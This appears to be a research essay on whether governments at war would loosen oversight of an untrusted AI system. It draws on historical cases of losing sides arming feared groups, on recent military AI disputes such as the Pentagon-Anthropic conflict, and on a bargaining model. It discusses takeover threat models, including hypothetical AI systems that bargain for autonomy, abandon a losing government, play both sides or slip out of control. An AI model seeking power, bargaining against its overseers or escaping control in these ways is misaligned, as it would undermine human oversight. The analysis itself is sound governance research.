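| Iraqi gas against rebels, March 1991 | Government in danger | Limit broken | Yes, though the rebels also could not retaliate |

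The gamble for resurrection explains these cases better than the other two mechanisms, mostly because it also predicts restraint when the leader can survive defeat. None of the cases clearly shows a limit unraveling because both sides knew the date of the last round. The third mechanism, a short future, poorly explains even the case where it should apply best. Germany had almost no future in the spring of 1945 but still kept its nerve agents in storage.

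Fear of retaliation fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Countries refrained from using gas against enemies who could immediately respond with gas, but Iraq used it against Iranians and Iraqi rebels, who could not. Fear of retaliation even helps explain why Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, since its command expected American help to arrive too late. But the threat of retaliation deterred Germany from using gas in 1945 only because someone in the chain of command still cared about German cities. Hitler evidently cared little, so the threat had to deter his officers and officials.

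A concession cap would lack some of this protection because breaches would be harder to detect and might involve fewer people. Nerve agents required factories, trains and gun crews, so many people could refuse or delay, whereas a few administrators might be able to loosen an AI system's oversight in an afternoon. If the system then took over work that officers and officials had done, the losing leader would need fewer of the kinds of people who had reasons to refuse in 1918 and 1945.

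## Case histories: losing sides that enlisted people they feared

Unlike poison gas, an untrusted AI system might bargain or change sides. Some factions faced that problem when they considered giving arms, freedom or territory to people they had refused to empower. The comparison covers only the faction's decision whether to make the offer. Enslaved people had every right to the freedom their owners feared to give them, whereas nobody has made as clear a case for releasing an AI system from oversight.

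### The Confederacy, 1864–65

By the end of 1863 the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that had left the United States, was short of soldiers and losing ground. On January 2, 1864, Major General Patrick Cleburne presented a plan to other generals of its Army of Tennessee. In *Patrick Cleburne's Proposal to Arm Slaves*, he proposed to start training a large reserve of slaves immediately and to guarantee freedom "within a reasonable time" to every slave who stayed loyal. Thirteen other officers signed the proposal. Cleburne argued that slavery had once strengthened the Confederacy but now supplied the enemy with recruits and spies.

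Cleburne also saw that a small concession could be riskier than a large one. Slaves with weapons and training would be "a thousand fold more dangerous" than before, and if they were not freed, they would have the same reason to revolt. The Confederacy therefore had to free them beyond any doubt. It could even offer them more than the Union could, because it could also free a soldier's wife and children and let the whole family stay in their old home.

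Most of the generals denounced Cleburne's plan, according to the historian Bruce Levine, whom Peterson (2013) interviewed. One of them told President Jefferson Davis, who wanted it kept quiet. By the end of January, the army had ordered Cleburne and his supporters to stop discussing it. The Confederacy would last another fifteen months, probably long enough to train a large force. But its states had seceded to protect slavery, so Cleburne was asking them to give up what they were fighting for. Few governments would see looser monitoring of an AI system as giving up their cause, so they would probably give in sooner.

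A year later, the Confederacy's leading general, Robert E. Lee, supported enlisting slaves. He still thought slavery was the best relationship between the two races while they lived side by side. But in *Letter from Robert E. Lee to Andrew Hunter*, dated January 11, 1865, he argued that the advancing Union army would free the slaves and enlist them anyway, so the Confederacy should enlist them first. He proposed immediate freedom for recruits, freedom for their families at the end of the war, and gradual emancipation for everyone else. Recruits had to be freed immediately to match the Union's offer, he reasoned, because slaves would not fight for later freedom when they could have it at once by going over to the enemy.

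Others in the government agreed. Secretary of State Judah P. Benjamin suggested sending slaves who volunteered to fight for their freedom straight to the trenches (*Letter from Judah P. Benjamin to Robert E. Lee (February 11, 1865)*). A week later, Lee told a congressman that enlisting slaves was "not only expedient, but necessary" and that the recruits should be free (*Letter from Robert E. Lee to Ethelbert Barksdale (February 18, 1865)*).

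The Confederate Congress offered much less. Its law of March 13, which passed by a single vote according to a book review on HistoryNet, let the president ask owners for the use of their slaves. If that raised too few troops, he could call on the states for up to 300,000 more of any color, but for no more than a quarter of any state's male slaves aged 18 to 45. The law, reproduced in the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Confederate Law Authorizing the Enlistment of Black Soldiers*, freed nobody unless the owner and the state agreed. The army's rules, issued ten days later, were more generous, requiring each recruit's consent and a document in which his owner granted him a free man's rights, as far as the owner could.

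Most owners refused. In letters of March 27 and 30, which HistoryNet has published, an aide wrote that Lee could not see what use the owners expected their slaves to be once the enemy had occupied the country. The aide added that if the Confederacy did not get these men, they would soon "be in arms against us". Lee was right about the owners' common interest, but an owner who gave up a slave bore the whole loss and gained only a tiny share of any military benefit.

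Lee surrendered 27 days after the Confederacy passed its law allowing Black men to enlist as soldiers. Levine estimates that about 60 joined the Confederate army in Richmond and Petersburg, and in an interview with Chamberlain (2015) he put the Confederacy's total at fewer than 100. The historian David Blight, quoted in *Black Confederates*, puts it below 200. By comparison, between 180,000 and 200,000 Black men served in the Union army and navy.

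The Union had also kept Black men out of its army at first. It began enlisting them on a large scale in 1863, when it was already the stronger side. So the winning side made the better offer and made it first, partly because it gave up so little by freeing its enemy's slaves. There was also no mutual limit left for the Confederacy to break in 1865. The case shows how long a losing side can refuse help it badly needs, but it is little evidence of whether a concession cap between two rivals would hold.

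### Rome after Cannae

Rome enlisted slaves in its war against Carthage, and it worked. In 216 BC, Hannibal's Carthaginian army killed around 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers in one day at Cannae, in southern Italy. Rome then bought about 8,000 young slaves from their owners, asked each one whether he was willing to serve, and armed them. The main source is the historian Livy, who wrote about two centuries later and liked stories with a moral, so the details may be unreliable.

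The recruits had to wait for their freedom. In 214 BC, before a battle near Beneventum, their commander, Tiberius Gracchus, promised to free any man who brought back an enemy's head. According to Livy, this reward stalled the attack, because the men spent so much time cutting off and carrying heads. Gracchus then told them to drop the heads and said they would go free only if the enemy fled. They won, and he freed them all.

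Several things made this safer than what Cleburne proposed. By 212 BC Rome had more than twenty legions in the field, and the former slaves filled only about two of them, so Rome could have survived a mutiny. Rome paid their owners. Hannibal tried to win over Rome's Italian allies rather than its slaves, so the recruits had no better offer. Rome also acted soon after a disaster, with years of war left to train the men and keep its promise.

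Many of them left the army when Gracchus died in an ambush in 212 BC, as if his death had discharged them, and the Senate had to send officers to find them. But they never turned on Rome. When Rome won the war in 201 BC, the same Senate was still in charge and Romans owned more slaves than ever.

### Germany and the Vlasov army

In the summer of 1942, the Germans captured Andrey Vlasov, a Soviet general who had helped defend Moscow. Catherine Andreyev's history *Vlasov and the Russian Liberation Movement* describes how some German officers wanted him to lead a Russian army against Stalin. In early 1943 they sent him to speak in occupied Russia. At one meeting he asked the crowd whether they wanted to be slaves of the Germans, and they shouted that they did not.

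Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, was furious when Vlasov said the Germans would one day be honored guests in a free Russia. *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler* records a June 1943 discussion about what to do with Russian prisoners and deserters. Hitler said Germany would "never build up a Russian army" and that he would rather have Russians as workers. Andreyev thinks Hitler also sensed that such an army might eventually turn on Germany.

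Yet the German army already depended on Soviet recruits, who served in scattered units under German control. When some of them defected to the partisans that September, Hitler demanded that the army disband all these units. The high command objected because it would have lost between 800,000 and a million men, and it moved the units to the Western Front instead. Hitler was willing to use Russians but not to give them their own command or political program. A government might likewise use an AI system everywhere but refuse it autonomy. The more the government relied on the system, the harder it would be to withdraw it after a warning sign.

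Himmler changed his mind in 1944. On September 16 he met Vlasov, apparently with Hitler's approval, and agreed to a Russian committee and to divisions under Vlasov's command. He did this partly because Germany was losing badly, but an SS officer had also been lobbying him, and others warned that a rival ministry would take over the project if the SS didn't. Once Himmler had control of the project, he was in no hurry to help. Agencies on one side of a war can compete for control of a feared group, which would make a cap harder to keep even if both governments wanted one.

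Vlasov believed that Himmler had promised him ten divisions, but in January 1945 he received two, both incomplete and poorly equipped. His committee had published a manifesto in Prague on November 14, 1944, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Vlasov Movement* (1944). It called for Stalin's overthrow, an honorable peace with Germany, private land for peasants and an end to forced labor. But Germany was still using Soviet forced laborers. In January Himmler banned beating these workers, but they still had to wear a badge that set them apart. Most of the people Vlasov had hoped to recruit were back under Soviet rule.

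His 1st Division, under General Sergei Bunyachenko, grew to about 20,000 men. On April 13, 1945, it attacked a Soviet bridgehead on the Oder and failed. Bunyachenko withdrew against German orders and marched south. When supplies ran low, he agreed to fight the Soviets near Brno, collected the supplies and marched on. The German field marshal in the area, Ferdinand Schörner, had no troops to spare and feared that other Russian units would retaliate if he attacked the division. Schörner did not tell the high command how serious the situation was.

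On May 6 the division joined a Czech uprising in Prague and fought German troops, including part of an SS division. Many of its men hated the Germans, and Bunyachenko feared that they would join the uprising without him. The division's leaders also wanted to show the Americans that they were not Nazi hirelings. The division left the next day, after learning that the Americans would leave Prague to the Soviets. Soviet troops captured Vlasov on May 12, and the Soviet Union hanged him and eleven others in August 1946. The Soviet Union never made his followers a comparable offer. In 1943 it had sent an agent to kill him, and in the last days of the war it urged his men to desert.

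The mutiny hurt Germany little, because Germany surrendered the same week. But it shows a weakness in any bargain made so late. Germany could no longer reward the division for loyalty or punish it for disobeying, and the men needed to impress whoever was about to win. An AI system that cared about its own future would have similar reasons to abandon a losing government.

### Two emperors and one Turkish ally

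The closest historical match to North and South bidding for one AI system comes from the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern part of the Roman Empire. When Emperor Andronikos III died in 1341, his heir, John V, was a child. The late emperor's chief minister, John Kantakouzenos, was soon at war with the boy's regents, who included his mother, Anna of Savoy.

Both sides wanted soldiers from the small Turkish states across the water in Anatolia. Byzantine rulers had hired Turks for generations, so this broke no firm rule, but everyone knew that these armies carried off plunder and slaves. In 1342 Kantakouzenos lost most of his support and fled to Serbia. Umur, the Turkish ruler of Aydin and an old friend, rescued his cause with ships and men. After crusaders seized Umur's harbor in 1344, Kantakouzenos turned to the Ottoman ruler Orhan, whose lands lay close to Constantinople.

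The regents also sought Orhan's support, but Orhan sided with Kantakouzenos, who gave him his daughter Theodora in marriage in 1346. The regents hired several thousand men from another Turkish state, but these men plundered the countryside instead of fighting Kantakouzenos. In February 1347 Kantakouzenos entered Constantinople and became senior emperor.

So far Orhan had received a bride and his soldiers had taken plunder. In the next civil war he also gained land. In 1352 he sent an army under his son Süleyman to help the Kantakouzenos family fight John V, who had Serbian and Bulgarian help. The army defeated John's allies but kept Tzympe, a fort on the European side of the Dardanelles. Kantakouzenos was trying to buy the fort back when an earthquake wrecked the walls of nearby Gallipoli in March 1354. Süleyman occupied the town and refused to leave, even for a larger sum. Kantakouzenos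 lost his throne before the end of the year.

Crusaders recaptured Gallipoli for the Byzantines in 1366. About ten years later, another Byzantine prince, Andronikos IV, gave it back to the Ottomans in return for help overthrowing his father. The Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453.

Kantakouzenos was desperate when he relied on Umur, but he was gaining the upper hand when he allied with Orhan. By then the regents were losing, and they were just as willing to call in Turks. Both sides kept seeking Turkish help after the original emergency had passed, because each expected the other to take whatever help it refused. Orhan made his biggest gain outside the deal of 1346, when an opportunity arose where his troops already were and no Byzantine ruler was strong enough to remove them.

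The fullest account should be read with caution because Kantakouzenos wrote it after his fall and had a lot to explain away. Turks had raided Europe long before 1341, and plague and Serbian conquests also weakened the empire, so the Ottomans might have gained a foothold even without the civil wars. The two sides also do not seem to have tried to agree to keep the Turks out, so the case shows what bidding without a cap can lead to but not whether a cap would have held.

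### Tlaxcala and the conquistador analogy

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztec Empire had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans first attacked the Spaniards, but after several costly battles they decided the newcomers would be more useful as allies against the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala was under heavy pressure but not about to fall, so the alliance was not a last-minute gamble.

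In mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out and killed many of his men. According to Spanish chroniclers, the city then asked Tlaxcala to join it against him. Xicotencatl the Younger, who had led the fight against the Spaniards in 1519, wanted to accept, but other leaders overruled him. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged during the 1521 campaign in which the Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans and other native allies captured and destroyed Tenochtitlan.

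Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute and a share of what they conquered, though historians cannot tell how much of this he said. They got better treatment than most of their neighbors and kept their own local government. But they became subjects of the Spanish crown and eventually paid tribute, and epidemics killed most of them within a century.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses the conquest to challenge the idea that an AI system could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. His *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes takeover as a kind of diplomacy. The conqueror persuades people to rally around it, defeats one rival at a time and uses each victory to gain allies for the next. He estimates that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He has also imagined people with AI advisers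 who win a war and then find that the advisers have become the real rulers.

Others have used the same history to question the analogy. Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, suggested that armor Aztec weapons could not pierce was close to a godlike power, because the Spaniards could do harm without suffering any. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, and that the Spaniards as a whole were nearly annihilated several times. If the technological gap was still decisive, as some military historians think, the case is weaker evidence of what a moderately capable AI system could do.

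Another objection is that disease explains Cortés's victory. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed many of its people, including its new ruler. Kokotajlo answers that the Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without help from disease. That is a fair reply to the claim that small forces win only through disease, but it does not show that Cortés could have won without smallpox.

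One commenter on the talk raised a more basic problem, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*: native peoples were rivals with their own plans, not a single group that Cortés could manipulate. Many were already looking for allies against the strongest power in the region, and the Tlaxcalans used Cortés at least as much as he used them. The victory of 1521 also did not give the Spaniards full control. For years afterward, they governed through local elites and collected tribute through existing systems.

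This version makes Cortés look less brilliant, but it may be more worrying as a precedent for AI. If rival factions are eager for an ally, an AI system would not need to be unusually persuasive to become one.

The Tlaxcalans also could not know how many more Spaniards would come. In 1520 a second Spanish force arrived to arrest Cortés, but most of its men joined him instead, more than doubling his army. His success was not typical. Kokotajlo guesses that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions in the Americas found little and starved. Anyone who studies only Cortés will overestimate how often a small group of outsiders can take power.

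### When the refusal broke and who gained

| Case | When the refusal broke | What the group got at once | What was promised or came later | The rival's response | Who held power afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederacy | Four weeks before Lee's surrender | Freedom for the few recruits whose owners agreed | Nothing in law | The Union had already offered more | The Union |
| Rome | Soon after Cannae, with 15 years of war left | Arms and a place in the army | Freedom, two years later | No similar offer | Rome |
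| Germany | Eight months before surrender | A committee and a manifesto | Ten divisions, of which two appeared | Propaganda and appeals to desert | The Soviet Union and its allies |
| Byzantium | No firm refusal, but greater reliance on Turks from 1342 | A marriage and plunder | A base in Europe, which the Ottomans took and kept | The regents also sought Turkish help | Kantakouzenos for seven years, and eventually the Ottomans |
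| Tlaxcala | After weeks of fighting Cortés | An ally against Tenochtitlan | Privileges, only partly honored | Tenochtitlan offered an alliance | Spain |

The two factions that held out until the end gained almost nothing from giving in. The feared group made a real difference only where a faction turned to it early enough to use its help. A bad defeat in the middle of a war may therefore be as dangerous to a concession cap as the final weeks. But these five well-known cases are not a representative sample, because rulers have hired many foreigners and armed many slaves in cases that never became famous.

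Who ended up in charge depended more on strength than on gratitude. Rome's recruits had no state of their own and were a small part of a large army. Orhan and Cortés each had a base beyond their partners' reach and could bring in more men.

### Where people and AI systems differ

Recruits need months of training, and both Cleburne and Lee warned that delay could make their plans useless. But an AI system already running on a government's computers could do more as soon as officials gave it more access. That concession might change the outcome even in the last weeks of a war, so a losing government would have a much better reason to make it than the Confederacy had for its own in March 1865.

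Everybody also knew that enslaved people wanted freedom. Lee could therefore work out what to offer, and Cleburne could argue that freeing them would remove their reason to revolt. If nobody can verify an AI system's goals, a government cannot tell whether a generous concession would satisfy the system or only make it more powerful.

Slaveholders, even if they acted selfishly, prevented most of the enlistment that the Confederate Congress had authorized. An AI system would not have thousands of separate owners who each had to give it up. Its developer might object, but a wartime government could probably overrule one company more easily than the Confederacy could overrule its slaveholders.

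Human recruits were also separate people. Rome's recruits drifted away when their commander died, and Bunyachenko worried that his men would act without him. Copies of one AI system might stay much more united. They could also work for both sides at once, which Orhan could not easily do. If the copies shared the same goals, the system would gain from concessions by either government and might not care which won.

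Some differences favor the government. It can test an AI system thousands of times before relying on it, which no general could do with a division, and it can retrain the system or delete a copy that misbehaves. It can also start with a small task on an isolated computer, much as Rome started with 8,000 men. But these advantages last only while the government controls the computers. A losing government might have to move the system to an ally's data centers to protect it from bombing, and then it would be as powerless to take the system back as Kantakouzenos was to recover Gallipoli.

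## Human oversight of military AI in recent wars

Armies already use AI systems to steer drones, suggest targets and sort intelligence. Recent wars can show how people treat oversight of these systems when keeping it means losing time, soldiers or targets. Several governments loosened it between 2023 and 2026, mostly when they were not close to defeat. None of these systems is known to have bargained for power in return for its help, so recent wars cannot show how a government would deal with one that did.

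### Drones that finish the attack

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. The pilot can call off the attack at the last moment if the target turns out to be an ambulance. But jamming often cuts the radio link close to the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and a computer on the drone tracks it and completes the attack even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack.

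Both Ukraine and Russia have moved in this direction. In the autumn of 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had gone further and, on a small scale, attacked targets without an operator. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is neutral, since Saker makes the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that fully autonomous warfare was a goal Ukraine had not yet reached.

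Terminal guidance can make a drone far more effective. In October 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at the Ukrainian defense technology program Brave1, said that most units hit their target with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He expected AI guidance to raise this to about 80 percent. A new pilot would then need an average of 1.25 drones per hit instead of ten. An army short of trained soldiers would want this even without enemy jamming. Ukraine's shortage was serious enough that it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024.

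Fiber-optic drones help to separate two motives for automating drones, which are resisting jamming and needing fewer soldiers. In 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, began flying drones that unwind a thin fiber-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs its own pilot, but both armies adopted these drones in large numbers. This suggests that they mainly wanted drones that would reach their targets, and did not object to having a person in control. The shortage of soldiers better explains attempts to let one operator supervise several drones at once.

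Fear of defeat explains less about why the two sides adopted this guidance software. Ukraine's government was in the greatest danger in early 2022, when Russian troops were outside Kyiv, and Ukraine adopted the software later. The comparison is imperfect, because the software was not ready in early 2022. Russia adopted the same technology while its army was advancing. Ukrainian officials cited Russia's conduct as a reason, but they were responding to Russian jamming, not to a Russian decision to loosen oversight. No single leader made the decision, since companies built the guidance modules, units tried them, and ministries approved and paid for the ones that worked.

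### Israel's target lists

Israel loosened its limits on risk to civilians within hours of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An order that afternoon let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, according to a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024. The order applied whether or not an AI system had suggested the target. A senior officer told the newspaper that commanders had believed Israel faced an existential threat. Israel was far stronger than Hamas, so their fear came from the surprise attack rather than from approaching defeat.

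In November the military halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat. The rules remained much looser than before the war. The military acknowledged changing them but said it had acted lawfully. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels, and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians.

How much Israeli officers relied on AI is more disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct, the army let officers use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.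 One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, the review would take that person more than 18 years. The pressure to shorten the review is understandable, but if the sample was representative, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there.

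The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law. In both accounts a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on whether that person did enough to catch a mistake, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

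One supplier, Microsoft, did limit how a military used its technology. In September 2025, it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

### American rules on human judgment

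The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains the three categories in Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.
- A human-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can watch it and stop it.
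- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The directive does not ban any of the three, but it requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding how and when to use a weapon without approving each shot. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the policy, says it also provides for rigorous reviews and for weapons that operators can shut off.

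The Department of Defense directive also has large gaps. Its text excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover North's first concession, cyber operations without human approval. It probably would also not cover a system like Lavender, which suggests targets but does not fire on them.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum that called for "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego objected that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might trigger such accidents to turn allies against American bases. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The formal rule had therefore remained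 in force through the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the first months of a war with Iran.

Meanwhile, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan. If Legro is right about the influence of military culture, such a command could matter more in a losing war than the wording of the directive.

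### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest dispute over oversight in 2026 was between the US military and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

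Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, change a model once it was deployed, or shut it down. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, but the government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. So the company had given up most of its ability to monitor Claude before the dispute began.

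In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

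One exchange in early December resembles the argument a losing government might make. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Under Secretary Emil Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call and ask for an exception in real time. The attack was hypothetical, but it served as a reason to drop the limit in advance.

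On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy that required every contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" term. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy also set up a board that could waive any requirement slowing the delivery of AI unless it was in a statute. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Hegseth wanted the military to adopt AI faster and more effectively than adversaries such as China. The case for speed thus rested partly on a worry about falling behind China, not on an accusation that China had abandoned a limit first.

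The Maduro raid worsened the dispute. The department said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about Claude's part in the raid. Amodei denied this when he met Hegseth on February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic three days from that meeting to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

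Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Even then, the two sides kept negotiating, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

The department could easily turn to another vendor. It was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael on February 25, and within a day they had a rough framework for a deal that allowed all lawful purposes. OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud and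 that this "fully" ruled out autonomous weapons, because they need software on board. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* objects that a model can also make battlefield decisions from a distant server. Anthropic had already rejected the same solution as inadequate.

The AI companies were in a position somewhat like that of North and South, except that the companies were sellers. If all four had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept the limits or do without their models. There is no sign that the companies tried to agree on this, and one that insisted alone mostly lost business to its competitors.

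### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued under two laws, and the results conflict. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. Lin noted that officials had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before they called it a threat. But the ruling left the department free to choose another vendor, so Anthropic could win the case and still not restore either limit on the military.

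The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the other designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld that designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

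On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The case was still open in November.

Both sides used the unpredictability of AI as an argument. Anthropic cited it as a reason to keep a person in charge of lethal decisions. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and she and a colleague suggested that this helped to justify distrust of Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A government that cannot verify an AI system's goals may therefore find it easier to distrust the developer than the software, and respond by removing the limits the developer set.

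The government's position has some merit. In a democracy, elected leaders decide how to fight, and a commander cannot consult a company while missiles are in flight. The department's spokesman also said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", which was what Anthropic feared. If that is true, the dispute was mostly about who could set the limit, and it does not prove that the military would have removed people from lethal decisions.

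### AI in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began at the end of February, after Hegseth issued the January order and the ultimatum, so it did not cause either. The war tested how the military would use AI in a large campaign. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions.

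The assurance that a human makes the final decision holds whether an officer studies a target for an hour or approves it after 20 seconds. To judge whether oversight weakened, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations officers received per hour, what share they rejected, and whether that share fell as the campaign sped up.

### Attempts to tighten the rules

Some American lawmakers responded to the push for speed by trying to make the limits firmer. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed rules that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft also required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. A separate bill, Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*,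 would set requirements for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons.

Much of the wording already appears in the directive, but a statute would be harder to remove. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, and Hegseth's board can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. By contrast, a June White House memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wanted to limit how the government used their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

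### Pressure without approaching defeat

| Change | When | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian and Russian drones finish attacks without a link to the pilot | From 2023 | Companies, units and ministries | Enemy jamming |
| Israeli officers may endanger more civilians per strike | October 7, 2023, partly reversed in November | Military leadership | The Hamas attack and its use of civilian cover |
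| Israeli officers reportedly accept Lavender's lists after a brief check | About two weeks later | The army, according to officers, though it denies this | A sample judged 90 percent accurate |
| US contracts must allow any lawful use of AI | January 9, 2026 | Hegseth | Speed, and competition with adversaries such as China |
| US directive on autonomous weapons to be revised | June 5, 2026 | Trump | Faster deployment |

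The United States made its changes while it was in a strong position. Israel loosened its rules on the first day of its war, which fits Morrow's finding that armies usually break limits early. Ukraine comes closest to a faction fighting for survival, but its stronger enemy adopted similar drones. In these cases, the usefulness of the tool and the speed of the fighting explain more than how close each side was to defeat.

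These cases may also be a poor guide to how a government about to fall would act, because none of these leaders had to choose between oversight and survival. They could also take back the control they gave up more easily than a government could revoke an AI system's access to its networks. An Israeli commander could tighten a strike rule with a new order, and a drone that has lost its pilot explodes or crashes within minutes.

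## How a losing side would bargain with an untrusted AI, and what could restrain it

Suppose South has only a 10 percent chance of winning its war with North, and values victory at 100 points and defeat at zero. Its government promises an AI system something worth 50 of those points if South wins, perhaps data centers and permanent autonomy. The promise lowers South's expected score by only 0.10 × 50 = 5 points, so a desperate government can promise almost anything. But the system can also work out that South will probably lose and that it will probably never receive what it was promised.

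### Promises and immediate concessions

The figure of 5 also holds only if the AI's help doesn't change South's chance of winning. If the help raises that chance to 30 percent, South gives up an expected 15 points by making the same promise. South still gains, because a 30 percent chance of keeping the other 50 points is worth 15, while fighting alone was worth 10. If the help raised the chance only to 15 percent, the deal would be worth 7.5 to South, and it would do better alone.

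North can also make offers. Suppose it would win 95 percent of the time with the system's help and 70 percent of the time if the system helped South. To keep the system from helping the enemy, North would promise it up to about 26 points and South up to about 83. South's offer is about three times as large, but the system would collect it only if South won, which would happen 30 percent of the time, so both offers are worth 25 points to the system. They match because the system's choice shifts either side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. As long as everyone agrees on the odds, South cannot outbid North with promises.

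The losing side can outbid North by offering the AI concessions that take effect now. In a hypothetical case, access to military networks would let the AI do 50 points of damage after the war to whichever government granted it. Leaders who don't care what happens after their own defeat will count that damage only if they expect to win.

| Payment | Expected cost to South's leaders | Expected cost to North's leaders | Expected value to the AI system |
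|---|---|---|---|
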